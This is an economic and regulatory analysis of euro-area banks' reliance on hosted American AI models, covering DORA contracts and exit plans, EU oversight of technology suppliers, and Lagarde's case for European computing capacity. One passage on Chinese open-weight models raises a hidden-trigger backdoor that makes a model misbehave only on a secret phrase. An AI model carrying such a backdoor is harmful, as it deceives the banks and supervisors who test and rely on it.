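A bank can also depend on a model through a service that isn't mainly about technology. For example, a company that handles the bank's paper mail might use an American model to read the letters. On 18 September 2026 the European Banking Authority published guidelines on suppliers of such services, which focus particularly on critical or important functions, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026).

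### The register and the assessment before signing

Under Article 28(3), a bank must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services and mark those that support critical or important functions. It must report new contracts to its supervisor at least once a year and hand over the full register on request. The ECB supervises significant banks, so it has the legal power to find out which of them buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

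The register may not show AI models built into other companies' products. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) points out that financial firms must also consider their dependence on a model's developer, even when their contract is with another software supplier.

Article 29 requires a bank to check, before it signs a contract for a critical service, whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank would end up with several such contracts with the same supplier or closely connected ones. The bank must then weigh the costs and benefits of the alternatives. If the supplier is outside the EU, the bank must consider how effectively the supplier's country enforces the law. If the supplier may subcontract the work, the bank must also consider the risks of that, especially when the subcontractors are outside the EU.

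These requirements don't limit how much a bank can rely on one company. DORA's preamble rejects strict caps "at this stage" because they might hinder business and restrict the freedom to make contracts. A bank may run every critical process on one American model if it has assessed the risk and can defend its choice to the ECB.

Article 29 is also poorly suited to assessing the risk of a government order, because rival American developers would not normally count as closely connected, even though one order could stop them all. The article concerns each bank's own dependence on suppliers. Under DORA, the Oversight Forum, a committee of EU and national supervisors, assesses dependence on technology suppliers across the financial sector, using the data that banks report.

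### What the contract must contain

Article 30 requires every contract for a technology service to name the countries where the supplier provides the service and processes data. The contract must also explain how the bank gets its data back when the contract ends, and set minimum notice periods for ending it.

A contract for a critical service must set precise performance targets and give the bank and its supervisor the right to inspect the supplier. The supplier must report any development that might seriously affect its ability to deliver. The contract must also require the supplier to keep providing the service for an adequate transition period while the bank moves to another supplier or takes the work in-house.

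The transition period is probably the most valuable of these terms for a bank that relies on a hosted model. If the contract sets it at nine months and the developer then chooses to leave Europe, the bank can hold the developer to the nine months and claim compensation if the developer leaves early. This works because the developer is free to keep providing the model and would lose money by breaking its promise.

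### Exit plans and the ECB's cloud guide

Article 28(8) requires an exit plan for every technology service that supports a critical or important function. The bank must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or giving customers a worse service. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and data to them. It must also document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The same article requires contingency measures to keep the business running if the supplier fails.

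The ECB (2025) explained what it expects of banks in a guide on outsourcing cloud services, completed on 16 July 2025. The guide is not legally binding, but a significant bank would need a good reason to ignore it because the ECB is its supervisor. It turns DORA's rules into detailed recommended practices, according to Jones Day's *New ECB Guide on Outsourcing Cloud Services to Cloud Service Providers* (2025). A hosted AI model is probably a cloud service for this purpose, though some of the advice suits ordinary computing better.

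The guide recommends that an exit plan list the tasks and skills involved, the main milestones, and rough estimates of time and cost, according to CMS's *ECB issues new guidance on outsourcing cloud services*. The bank should allow enough time to find another supplier or take over the work itself, and ideally keep a list of qualified alternatives. The guide also encourages banks to make their systems easier to move. One method is containerisation, which packages a program with everything it needs to run so that it can move between clouds. A bank could use this method to move a fraud model it had trained itself, but not a hosted frontier model, because the developer keeps the weights.

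The guide also says that the sudden failure of a cloud service must not push a bank past the limits it sets on each service's downtime and data loss, as PayTechLaw's *ECB Guide on Cloud Outsourcing* explains. For critical functions, the ECB suggests using several suppliers, data centres in different regions, or a mix of cloud and other systems. Banks should get trained staff to test these arrangements independently instead of relying only on certificates.

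Public evidence on how well banks have prepared is incomplete. The ECB's 2025 workshops found gaps in fallbacks for fraud-detection AI. Suppliers caused a third of technology failures, according to Risk.net's coverage of the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). This suggests that fallbacks are worthwhile, but the figure doesn't measure the quality of banks' exit plans. Even a bank with an excellent plan for leaving its data centre may have no plan for replacing its AI model.

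Supervisors have paid more attention to AI since the summer. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets called for greater resilience to the cyber risks from advanced models and more consistent supervision of them, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026). *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026), which is based on a Reuters story, reports that by October regulators in Europe and the United States were asking banks about AI agents, Chinese-built models and plans for recovering from cyberattacks. The use of Chinese models matters for exit planning because a Chinese open-weight model is one of the obvious fallbacks if banks lose access to American ones.

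### Which suppliers the EU oversees directly

DORA also allows the three authorities to designate some technology suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. Article 31 requires them to consider how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, and the importance of the financial firms that use it. They must also weigh how much those firms' critical functions rely on the supplier, including through subcontractors, and how hard it would be to replace. The Commission spelled out these criteria in Delegated Regulation 2024/1502, which Elvinger Hoss Prussen's *DORA (Digital Operational Resilience Act)* (2026) reprints. A supplier can apply for designation itself, and the authorities then have six months to decide.

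The authorities published their first list of critical technology suppliers on 18 November 2025, after collecting data from firms' registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). It names 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP are also on the list, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) adds that the list covers data centre companies and providers of technology made specifically for finance.

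Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the list. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are on it as cloud companies, and all three resell other developers' models. Google also develops the frontier model Gemini, so the EU already oversees part of one leading AI developer. DORA requires the authorities to update the list every year, but they do not seem to have published a second one by 3 December 2026, when Business Quarter still reported the original 19.

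PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports that regulators at a conference in Paris on 2 December signalled that DORA could eventually cover specialist AI companies. Business Quarter reported that Marc Andries, who directs the authorities' joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there was no timetable. A developer might want to join because a bank could more easily justify using a supplier that the EU already oversees.

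### What the overseers can do

One of the three authorities becomes the lead overseer for each designated supplier. Its powers differ a good deal in strength.

| What the lead overseer can do | DORA article | What happens if the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information by formal decision | 37 | A daily penalty |
| Examine records and summon the supplier's representatives | 38 | A daily penalty |
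| Inspect premises in the EU | 39 | A daily penalty, and supervisors may require banks to end their contracts |
| Inspect premises outside the EU | 36 | No inspection, because the supplier must consent and the host country must not object |
| Recommend changes, such as better security or different contract terms | 35 and 42 | The supplier must explain itself within 60 days, and the overseer can publicise an inadequate answer |
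| Demand a report on what the supplier did about the recommendations | 35 | A daily penalty |

The daily penalty can reach 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover and can continue for up to six months. A supplier with a turnover of €73 billion a year, or €200 million a day, would pay at most €2 million a day, or about €365 million over six months. That is 0.5% of its annual turnover, which is enough to discourage it from hiding documents but not enough to ruin it.

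The overseer cannot impose this penalty on a supplier for rejecting a recommendation. If the risk remains, Article 42 allows the banks' supervisors, as a last resort, to make the banks suspend their use of the service or end their contracts. A supplier that wants to keep its European customers would take that threat seriously, but it is useless against a supplier whose own government has ordered it to stop serving them, because the banks would already have lost the service.

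Oversight could still help banks before any order. The overseer examines how easily customers can move their data and applications elsewhere, and it can recommend terms that limit the damage to the whole sector if one supplier fails. If Anthropic or OpenAI joined the list, the overseer could ask how the company would warn European banks of an order and how quickly it could help them switch suppliers. The overseer would also learn how many banks would need to switch at once.

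### Why the EU requires a subsidiary

Under Article 31(12) of DORA, financial firms may use a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. Legislators required the subsidiary because penalties are hard to enforce against a company with no presence in the EU. The supplier can still run the service from anywhere, and DORA does not require it to store or process data in the EU.

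European authorities can therefore question and fine the subsidiary, but it may not be able to keep a model running. The first DORA list of third-party providers includes some EU subsidiaries, but regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*.

An AI developer's subsidiary would have the same weakness. It might sign the contracts and employ the support staff while its American parent owned the model and controlled the computers. The June order applied to any foreign person, which would ordinarily include a company incorporated in Dublin, so the subsidiary would have lost access along with its customers.

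Moving the model to a data centre in the EU wouldn't necessarily solve this, because American export rules can still apply to technology after it leaves the United States. A subsidiary would be safer if it had its own copy of the weights and could legally and technically run the model without its parent, but DORA doesn't require that.

### What a sudden order does to an exit plan

Banks usually write exit plans assuming they will have some notice and an alternative to switch to. Suppose a bank needs four months to replace its AI model and its contract guarantees a six-month transition, which leaves two months to spare. If a government order stops the service immediately, the bank will have no model to use during the four months it needs to replace it.

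The transition clause doesn't help because a contract between two companies cannot override a foreign government's law. The developer would almost certainly obey the order, as Anthropic did in June, and break its promise to the bank. The bank might sue for compensation, though contracts often excuse a supplier when the law forbids it to deliver. Even if the bank won, the money would come long after it needed the service.

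The alternative supplier named in a bank's plan may also be unavailable. The same order may cover it, it may be short of capacity, or it may be unwilling to help, as Amsterdam Trade Bank found. A bank can reduce these risks by reserving capacity in advance and asking the supplier whether it would serve the bank in such a case, rather than only listing it in the plan.

DORA does provide for political risk, though. Article 15 requires the authorities to write detailed standards for testing continuity plans, and under these standards tests must consider the possible failure of a supplier and, where relevant, political risks in the supplier's country. The ECB would therefore have a good legal basis for asking significant banks to test what they would do if every hosted American model stopped working overnight. Such a test would probably reveal more than another review of the exit plans, because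 banks would have to manage without either a notice period or the most popular substitutes.

### Fallbacks that work whatever the cause

A defender of the rules could reply that a bank doesn't need to predict why a model will become unavailable. If staff can check suspicious payments by hand, they can do so after a fire, a bankruptcy or an order from Washington. The bank can also switch to a second model that it has already tested and connected, unless the same event stops both. Downtime limits apply whatever the cause, since they run from the moment the service fails.

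The best argument for DORA as a protection against losing access to AI is that a bank meeting the ECB's expectations for sudden failures would have a way to keep its critical services running from the first night, even if its exit plan didn't cover export controls. A bank can also justify the cost without believing that Washington is likely to cut Europe off, because outages and software faults are much more common than government orders.

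Continuity plans are mostly for failures that somebody is trying to repair, while exit plans are for departures in which the old service keeps running for a while. An order can stop the service as suddenly as an outage, and permanently. If a bank's staff can do the work by hand as a fallback for ten working days before the backlog becomes unmanageable, but a replacement model takes 60 working days to introduce, the bank would have no adequate way to do the work for 50 working days. A supervisor who reviewed the two plans separately might reasonably approve both. Supervisors should therefore check that the fallback can last as long as the exit would take.

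Manual procedures also work only if staff still know how to do the work. A bank can test this easily by turning the model off for a day and having staff take over. A longer exercise would give better evidence, because people can work unusually hard for one day.

Some uses of frontier models have no manual equivalent. A bank could not hire enough security specialists to search all its software as quickly as Mythos can, and older tools might miss the most serious flaws. To keep that protection, the bank would need a model of similar ability that the same order did not cover, and complying with DORA would not help if nobody sells one.

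## Building European computing capacity and models

In Vienna on 14 September 2026, about two weeks before the Frankfurt speech, Lagarde argued that Europe must become a producer of AI (*A new age of capital*, ECB, 2026). She wanted more data centres in Europe, and models that are "good enough" for most tasks and run on European infrastructure. With these, a foreign government could still cut Europe off, but the threat would lose its force.

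If a foreign order cut off the AI model a bank was using, European models could provide a replacement that the same order could not stop. An exit plan only assumes that such a replacement exists. How much European models protected the bank would depend on who controlled the chips and data centres, and on how good a model the bank's work required.

### Lagarde's argument in Vienna

Lagarde said that within a few years AI will be screening goods at borders, choosing which tax returns to audit, dispatching trains, watching hospital patients and clearing bank payments. If a foreign supplier then withdrew access or changed its terms, every sector would feel the effect at once, according to Reuters' *Europe facing unprecedented risk of being cut off from AI, Lagarde warns* (2026). She said no trade partner has ever had such leverage over Europe, and a country could use it in talks on tariffs or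 digital taxes.

This scenario is hypothetical and assumes a very broad withdrawal of access. The June order covered two models from one company, and customers could still use that company's other models. A government would have to cut off access to most of the leading hosted models, or to the cloud services they run on, to affect every sector at once.

A change in terms is easier to imagine. A supplier could raise its prices, or its government could attach conditions to continued service, without causing a crisis that would lead that country's own companies to protest. A European alternative would help here even if few customers used it. Suppose a bank pays €1 million a year for an American model, and a European one would do the job acceptably for €1.3 million. The American supplier couldn't raise its price far above €1.3 million without losing the bank. Without an alternative, it could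 charge almost as much as the bank would pay to avoid going back to manual work.

Lagarde also described an "awkward choice", Stan reported. Europe could adopt AI slowly because it cannot protect its data, and give up growth. Or it could adopt AI quickly, depend heavily on other countries and risk losing the freedom to organise its economy by its own values, according to *拉加德：欧洲再不支棱，小心被中美切断AI供应* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 观察者网 relayed The Guardian's reporting. Lagarde proposes European data centres as the way to avoid both problems.

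Lagarde added that Europeans are already paying for the AI boom. American technology companies borrow so much in Europe that they push up other borrowers' costs, and European pension funds hold a lot of American technology shares. This is a weaker argument for building at home, because a pension fund that owns those shares also receives the profits and might earn less from European data centres.

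### Where the figures come from

Lagarde said that the United States hosts three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity and Europe 5%. *ECB’s Boris Vujčić says fast AI adoption could lift euro area productivity* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, gave nearly the same shares in Paris on 4 December and put China's at around 15%. The American and Chinese shares probably come from a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers by the research group Epoch AI, which has matching figures. The shares are somewhat old, and they are approximate because Epoch AI estimated that its survey covered only 10–20% of the world's total, but measurement error is unlikely to account for a fifteen-to-one gap between the United States and Europe.

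The shares are based on where the computers are, not who owns them. If Amazon built a large data centre in Germany, Europe's share would rise, but a US order could still stop the service.

Lagarde said that Europe has too little data centre capacity to meet its own demand, and that on current trends the gap will grow more than sixfold within a decade, or about 20% a year. This doesn't mean Europe needs six times as many data centres, because the gap is the difference between demand and capacity. If customers want 110 units of computing and Europe can supply 100, the gap is 10. If demand then grows to 360 and capacity triples to 300, the gap is 60. Companies can send at least some of the excess work to data centres abroad, which makes the gap a rough measure of Europe's dependence on them. She put the shortfall at up to €600 billion over ten years, or €60 billion a year.

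Her figure of a productivity gain of up to 4% over a decade means that, after ten years, an hour's work would produce up to 4% more than it otherwise would. This fits the ECB staff estimates that Vujčić presented in December, which found that fast and broad adoption of AI would add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. An extra 0.4 points a year compounds to about 4% over ten years. With slower adoption, the gain would be roughly half as large.

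These estimates are much lower than those Lagarde used earlier. In November 2025 she cited work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that suggested 0.8 to 1.3 points a year, based on comparisons with the American digital boom of the 1990s and the spread of electricity in the 1920s. In March 2026 she mentioned estimates of up to 1.5 points, according to The Brussels Times' *ECB chief warns shifting economy defies forecasts amid AI and trade turmoil*. Over a decade, 1.5 points a year would compound to about 16%, four times her September figure.

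More importantly for her remedy, the 4% comes from using AI. A German manufacturer would contribute just as much to it by becoming more productive with an American model as with a French one. The figure is a reason to adopt AI quickly, and it supports building AI in Europe only if European supply makes adoption faster or safer.

### How Lagarde's position changed

Ten months before her Vienna warning, Lagarde (2025) argued in *The transformative power of AI*, a speech in Bratislava, that Europe should put adoption first: "Our goal should not be to out-build the leading AI models". She said Europe had missed the chance to be a first mover but could be a "strong second mover" by using existing technology across its many industries. She argued that a shortage of compute slows the development of models but need not stop companies from using them.

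Lagarde was already worried about dependence, and in the same speech she proposed safeguards for a strategy of adopting AI. She said Europe should avoid single points of failure and maintain a minimum capacity in chips and data centres, and that the EU should enforce open standards so that customers could move between competing models.

In *Preparing for geoeconomic fragmentation*, delivered at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Lagarde (2026) distinguished three strategies: independence, making oneself indispensable, and spreading supply across partners. She warned that pursuing independence in sectors where Europe lags far behind, such as full autonomy in chip making, could impose costs on the companies that buy from those sectors. Frontier AI is another such sector, so her warning is a reason for caution about producing more of it in Europe.

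Lagarde's message changed gradually after the June order. Vasques and Bertuzzi reported in *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU* that when she spoke to business leaders in Geneva in August, she mostly discussed Europe's fragmented markets and the difficulty of raising capital. By September she was calling for Europe to produce AI, partly to preserve its autonomy, and by October she was describing access to AI as a matter of national security.

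Lagarde's position has changed, but less than the headlines suggest. In Vienna she still wanted rapid adoption, and she asked for models that are good enough rather than the best in the world. That lower target partly answers her own warning from Munich, because following the leaders costs much less than overtaking them. The biggest change was in the role she gave European capacity, which went from a minimum reserve in November to the main protection in September.

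In his December speech, Vujčić called for Europe to build its own computing power, chips and skills while continuing to adopt technology from elsewhere, according to EconoTimes' *ECB's Vujčić says AI could lift euro area productivity growth* (2026).

### EU programmes and the money behind them

The European Commission had started on this well before the June order. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, very large data centres for developing and running advanced models. Under its plan of April 2025, the EU would get up to five of them, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in gigafactories, at 60 proposed sites in 16 countries. It also set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, and announced a Cloud and AI Development Act to help achieve it.

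Interest was evidently sufficient, but the €20 billion is only a thirtieth of the €600 billion that Lagarde said could be missing. Private investors would have to provide most of the rest. According to *Lagarde in Wien* (Ecker, 2026), she and Austria's president, Alexander Van der Bellen, agreed in Vienna that only an integrated European capital market could mobilise enough private savings.

That integration is slow, and the EU's Savings and Investment Union, a package of laws meant to connect national capital markets, was still under negotiation in August. Vasques and Bertuzzi reported that legislators hoped for a deal by the end of 2026 but that governments were still divided, particularly over central supervision of the markets. A second proposal, EU Inc., would let a company choose a single EU-wide legal form instead of working with 27 national systems. Its supporters expected approval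 by the end of 2026 too. Both proposals might help a European AI company grow, but neither would directly fund data centres.

In Bratislava, Lagarde named high energy costs and long permit delays as particular problems for data centres in Europe. Even a well-funded project could therefore take years to provide any capacity, and euro-area banks would remain dependent on foreign models in the meantime.

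### Mistral and the supply of European models

Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, is the best-known European developer of large general-purpose models. It has published the weights of many of them and lets businesses run its commercial models on their own machines. BNP Paribas, one of the euro area's largest banks, agreed in 2024 to use Mistral's commercial models, and the British bank HSBC made a similar agreement in 2025. Mistral has since bought Emmi AI, a start-up in Linz, Austria, as Ecker mentioned.

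The agreements with BNP Paribas and HSBC suggest that large banks find Mistral's models good enough for some of their work. They are weaker evidence that a bank could do without American models, because a bank can sign with Mistral and keep its other suppliers.

Europe produces few notable AI models. Lagarde said that the United States produced 59 in 2025 and China 35, while France and the United Kingdom produced one each. The count is a poor guide to whether Europe has a usable fallback, since one good model can serve every bank in the euro area. But a region with one or two developers has little protection if one of them fails, falls behind or accepts a foreign buyer. If all significant banks named Mistral in their exit plans, they would again rely on a single supplier, even though it is European.

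### Testing the remedy at each layer

A European model running on European computers would still need foreign chips. Mistral announced in 2025 that its data centre service near Paris would start with 18,000 chips from the American company Nvidia. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to 17 of the 27 EU countries. The Trump administration dropped it in May, just before companies had to comply.

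A stop on chip exports would reduce Europe's computing capacity gradually. A European data centre with 100,000 chips that retires a fifth of them every year would have 80,000 after a year without deliveries. If its purpose is to keep essential services running in an emergency, that would be enough for some time. But if it serves customers whose demand has grown by a fifth, to the equivalent of 120,000 chips, it could meet only two-thirds of that demand. American chips are therefore acceptable for an emergency reserve, but if Europe relies on them for Lagarde's larger aim of closing a growing gap, that aim depends on continued American sales.

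Ownership of the data centre matters more in the first days, since a US order to an American cloud company would also stop a European model running on its servers. The ECB's own language-model service has 4,700 active users and has processed more than 1.7 million requests this year, EconoTimes reported, and its AI systems process and store their data in the EU. This helps to keep the data confidential but does not settle whether someone abroad could stop the service. To count towards Lagarde's remedy, new capacity would need an operator that can keep it running without a foreign parent company's consent.

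Lagarde's formula, as Reuters reported it, requires the model to run on European infrastructure but, read literally, doesn't require its developer to be European. A Chinese open-weight model that a bank had downloaded to a European-owned data centre would qualify, and an American order couldn't cut off the bank's access to it.

A developer could still train a model to behave normally until it receives a particular phrase, which a bank's tests might never include. A bank could accept this risk for summarising public documents if staff checked the results, but it would be unwise to let the same model write code for a payment system. Beijing could also stop Chinese companies from publishing newer models, which would leave banks with an increasingly outdated version.

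Lagarde's order of spending, with data centres first and models second, makes sense because open-weight models are available from elsewhere. Europe could start by running those models in data centres it controls. Without such data centres, it would depend on foreign clouds even if it had excellent models of its own.

### Which bank tasks a good-enough model could do

Some tasks require the same standard every year. An invoice is no harder to read in 2028 than in 2026, so a model that reads invoices reliably today will still do so after better models appear. For other tasks, the standard rises because an opponent is also improving. A model that searches for security flaws has to find them before an attacker's model does, and the attacker may have a newer one.

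The judgements in the table are estimates for a bank that has already tested the model on its own work.

| Task | What the model must match | Would a good-enough model do? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices, contracts and letters | A fixed level of accuracy | Yes, with staff handling the difficult cases |
| Answering routine customer questions | What customers will tolerate | Mostly, with more calls passed to staff |
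| Helping programmers write code | The bank's own deadlines | Yes, though the work would go more slowly |
| Credit scoring and fraud detection | Borrowers' and criminals' changing behaviour | Banks mostly used other techniques in 2025, so a frontier model may not be needed |
| Finding flaws in the bank's software | The best tools that attackers have | Only partly, and less so as the gap grows |

Most of what banks now use generative AI for falls in the first three rows. Lagarde's target is sensible for that work, and it should become easier to meet as European and open-weight models improve.

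However, banks may come to need more from a fallback model. Suppose a bank uses a frontier model to extract the figures from a loan application, and an employee makes the decision. A good-enough fallback can take over the extraction. Two years later, the bank lets the frontier model gather missing documents, question the applicant and prepare the decision by itself. The fallback can still extract the figures, but nobody is left to do the other steps. Whether a fallback is good enough therefore depends on how the bank has organised its work, so the bank should repeat its tests whenever it gives the main model more to do.

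Cyber defence is the hardest case. In well under a year, models went from getting about a third of the way through the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack, on average, to being able to finish it. If a European model were that far behind, a bank using it might miss flaws that an attacker with a newer model could exploit. The European model would still find some flaws and could help write and test repairs, but for cyber defence Europe would need either a model close to the frontier or continued access to American ones such as Mythos.

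Cyberattacks are the AI risk that worries Lagarde most, but a good-enough model helps least with cyber defence. Her remedy works much better against the slower danger that banks and the rest of the economy become unable to work without a foreign supplier.

### What a European reserve is worth

Lagarde is arguing partly for insurance against a cut-off. As an illustration, if there were a 5% chance each year of a cut-off that cost Europe €40 billion, the expected loss would be €2 billion a year (0.05 × €40 billion), which is roughly what such insurance might be worth.

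A reserve is worth only the part of the loss that it prevents, so an average loss of €2 billion a year would not justify spending that much on one. If European models could take over work that accounts for 60% of the loss, the reserve would save €1.2 billion a year on average. Europe would still lose the other €0.8 billion, for example because some tasks needed a better model.

Lagarde's estimate of the data centre gap implies spending €60 billion a year, fifty times that saving. But data centres also earn money in years when nothing goes wrong, so the cost of the insurance is how much more Europe pays for capacity it controls than for the foreign alternative. If the difference were 2%, it would come to €1.2 billion a year, the same amount the reserve saves. If it were 10%, Europe would pay €6 billion a year for protection worth €1.2 billion.

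A cut-off that stopped trains, tax offices, hospitals and payments together, as Lagarde described, might cost €400 billion. The same reserve would then be worth €12 billion a year and would justify paying 20% more. The economic case therefore rests heavily on her claim that every sector would suffer at once, and is much weaker for a limited cut-off like the one in June.

The reserve could save more if it also deterred cut-offs. A government that wanted a concession might not threaten one if it knew that Europe could manage without its models. If this halved the yearly chance of a €40 billion cut-off from 5% to 2.5%, the remaining expected loss would be €0.4 billion a year, and the reserve would save €1.6 billion a year instead of €1.2 billion. It would not have deterred the June order, though, since officials were apparently reacting to a security flaw and wanted nothing from Europe.

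Nobody has good evidence for 5% or any other figure. The calculation is more useful for showing what the answer depends on. It also leaves out the reasonable aversion to disaster that leads households to pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

Banks that fear losing their AI models could protect their essential document work without waiting for a gigafactory, and for far less than €600 billion. If each document takes 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, the hypothetical bank that reads 40,000 documents a day would need to process 200 million tokens in an eight-hour day, or about 7,000 a second. If one server with advanced AI chips handles 5,000 tokens a second and costs €400,000, the bank needs two. Servers for 110 significant banks would cost €88 million. Staff, electricity, security and testing might cost several times as much, and banks have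 many other tasks, but the total would still be tiny next to the sums Lagarde discussed.

### Objections from supporters of faster adoption

Critics who would put AI adoption first can quote Lagarde's speech in Bratislava. Other ECB officials have made similar arguments, including Philip Lane, the bank's chief economist. In March 2026 he called for faster use of AI to close the gap with the United States, according to Crowdfund Insider's *ECB Prepares for Digital Transformation, Anticipating Impact of AI, Tokenized Finance* (2026).

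The ECB's estimates strongly support this view. If governments pressed companies to use only European models, and this slowed adoption enough to halve the 4% gain, the euro area would give up about €320 billion a year by the end of the decade, based on annual output of roughly €16 trillion. That is far more than the €2 billion expected loss in the illustration, and more than the expected loss in most plausible versions of it.

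But this is an argument against forcing companies to use European models, which neither Lagarde nor Vujčić has proposed. A bank can use an American model every day and keep a European one tested and ready. The serious drawback is that this takes public money and management time that Europe could have spent on helping companies use AI well.

Lagarde's awkward choice suggests a further reply, that companies worried about their data would adopt AI faster if they could run it on European computers. This is probably true to some extent of banks, which hold very sensitive data. But in the economy as a whole, dependence on foreign models doesn't seem to have held back use very much. Stanciuc reported that the proportion of euro-area employees who work with AI has doubled since 2024 and now exceeds 50%.

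Competition may matter more than computing capacity for AI adoption. According to research that Lagarde cited in August, when a company believes that the share of its domestic competitors investing in AI has risen by one percentage point, its own expected rate of AI investment rises by about 0.6 points. Cyprus Mail's *Lagarde says Europe must scale up to revive long-term growth* (2026) explained that this effect largely stops at national borders. Removing barriers between EU countries might therefore increase adoption more than new data centres would, and it would cost governments less.

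### Using several foreign suppliers instead

Another option is to spread the risk among foreign suppliers. Lagarde called this strategy diversification in her Munich remarks. It is cheap, and banks can start now. Adding more American suppliers gives little protection against a broad US order, but a bank could combine a hosted American model with a Chinese open-weight model run on its own machines, and no single order to a developer would stop both.

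Using a downloaded model is a serious alternative to a programme of European models. For routine document work, it would give a bank most of the protection at a fraction of the price, as long as the bank controlled the computers. A European developer could also repair faults, answer supervisors' questions about how it trained the model, and promise a next version under a contract that European courts can enforce. These services matter most when an emergency lasts for years, or when a bank needs the model for work that it would not trust to a Chinese one.

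## What bargaining power Europe has over access to AI

For cyber defence in particular, Europe will depend on American models such as Mythos for some time. How safe that is depends on whether Washington would deliberately cut Europe off and what Europe could do in return.

### How likely a cut-off is

The US government could have quite different reasons for withholding AI models, and the reason affects how long Europe would go without them.

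| Situation | What Washington wants | What would end it | How likely it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security restriction that also hits Europe | To keep a dangerous model from rivals or criminals | The developer fixes a flaw, or officials clear European users | It happened in June 2026 and could easily happen again |
| A threat in a trade dispute | A concession, for example on digital taxes | One side gives way | A threat is plausible, but Washington is less likely to carry it out |
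| A lasting denial | To keep the most capable AI for itself | Europe finds a substitute, or US policy changes | Unlikely for models in general, less so for a few with dangerous abilities |

These likelihoods are rough judgements, because a single order is too little history for calculating a probability.

Repeated security restrictions could add up to a lasting denial of access, even if nobody intended it. Large American banks were using Mythos by April, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had Mythos 5 in September, about five months later. If every new model reached Europe five months late, and developers released a better one every five months, Europe would never have the best model.

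### Reasons to expect continued supply

American technology companies earn a great deal in Europe. The EU bought about €427 billion of services from the United States in 2023, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, took 29% of its 2024 revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa. AI developers need foreign customers to help pay for their data centres, so they too would oppose a long, broad cut-off. The prospect of lost revenue protects Europe much less against a short order covering one or two models, like the one in June.

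US policy also favours exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme promoting complete packages of American AI abroad, from chips to models and applications. The department, led by Howard Lutnick, was therefore responsible for promoting AI exports when it sent Anthropic the June letter. In August 2025 the EU said in a joint statement with the United States that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

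The export programme is meant to keep other countries from relying on Chinese AI, and an unreliable American supply undermines that aim. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, allies began discussing a future without guaranteed access to the most capable AI after the June order. Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, so each cut-off gives customers another reason to try one.

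American officials have noticed the damage to their country's reputation as a supplier, and they seem to care about it. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) reported that fears of a US "kill switch" had reached the G7 summit in France by 17 June. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, later told American diplomats to rebut these fears, and his department circulated talking points worldwide, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*.

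But the more American AI Europe buys as a result of export promotion, the more revenue the United States would lose in a cut-off and the more harm Europe would suffer. Whether this makes the United States more or less tempted to threaten a cut-off depends on which side thinks it can hold out longer.

### Threats that nobody carries out

In its report on Lagarde's Vienna remark about AI access as leverage in negotiations, Reuters noted that transatlantic trust had recently been damaged by tariffs, American demands to take over Greenland and the withdrawal of US troops from Europe over political disagreements.

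Trump has already made a threat close to the one Lagarde had in mind. In August 2025 he threatened countries that tax or regulate American technology companies with new tariffs and with restrictions on exports of American technology and chips. Several EU countries have digital taxes. He did not mention AI models, but the June order later showed that export controls could stop a hosted model.

Washington has also used technology to pressure friendly governments. In March 2025 it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing Kyiv to negotiate, and the American satellite company Maxar suspended Ukrainian users' access to some images. That December the United States suspended a technology agreement with Britain that covered AI, reportedly to get more out of trade talks. Both cases make it harder to assume that an ally is safe, but neither shows that Washington would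 cut off Europe's commercial AI services, because Ukraine was in a far weaker position than the EU and the British agreement was about cooperation rather than commercial services.

The pressure continued after Lagarde's October speech, with the US ambassador to the EU warning of consequences if Brussels restricted SpaceX's access to European radio frequencies, according to 15min's Lithuanian report on a Financial Times story. The dispute was about satellites, but it followed the pattern Lagarde feared, in which Washington responds to a European decision about technology with a warning.

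A threat can succeed even if the government making it would rather not carry it out. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax and promised new tariffs, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. His January 2026 threat to impose tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland failed. He withdrew it within days, after European leaders had openly discussed retaliation and markets had fallen.

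Suppose, for illustration, that Washington demands a concession worth €3 billion and threatens a cut-off that would cost Europe €40 billion. If European governments see a 10% chance that Washington would carry out the threat, refusing costs them €4 billion on average, so giving in is cheaper. If Europe had fallback models that prevented 60% of the damage, the cut-off would cost €16 billion and refusing would cost €1.6 billion on average, less than the concession. Fallback models would therefore give Europe bargaining power even if they didn't match American ones, because Europe would have less to lose. The calculation leaves out later demands, which would probably come sooner if Europe gave in easily.

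### ASML's machines as leverage

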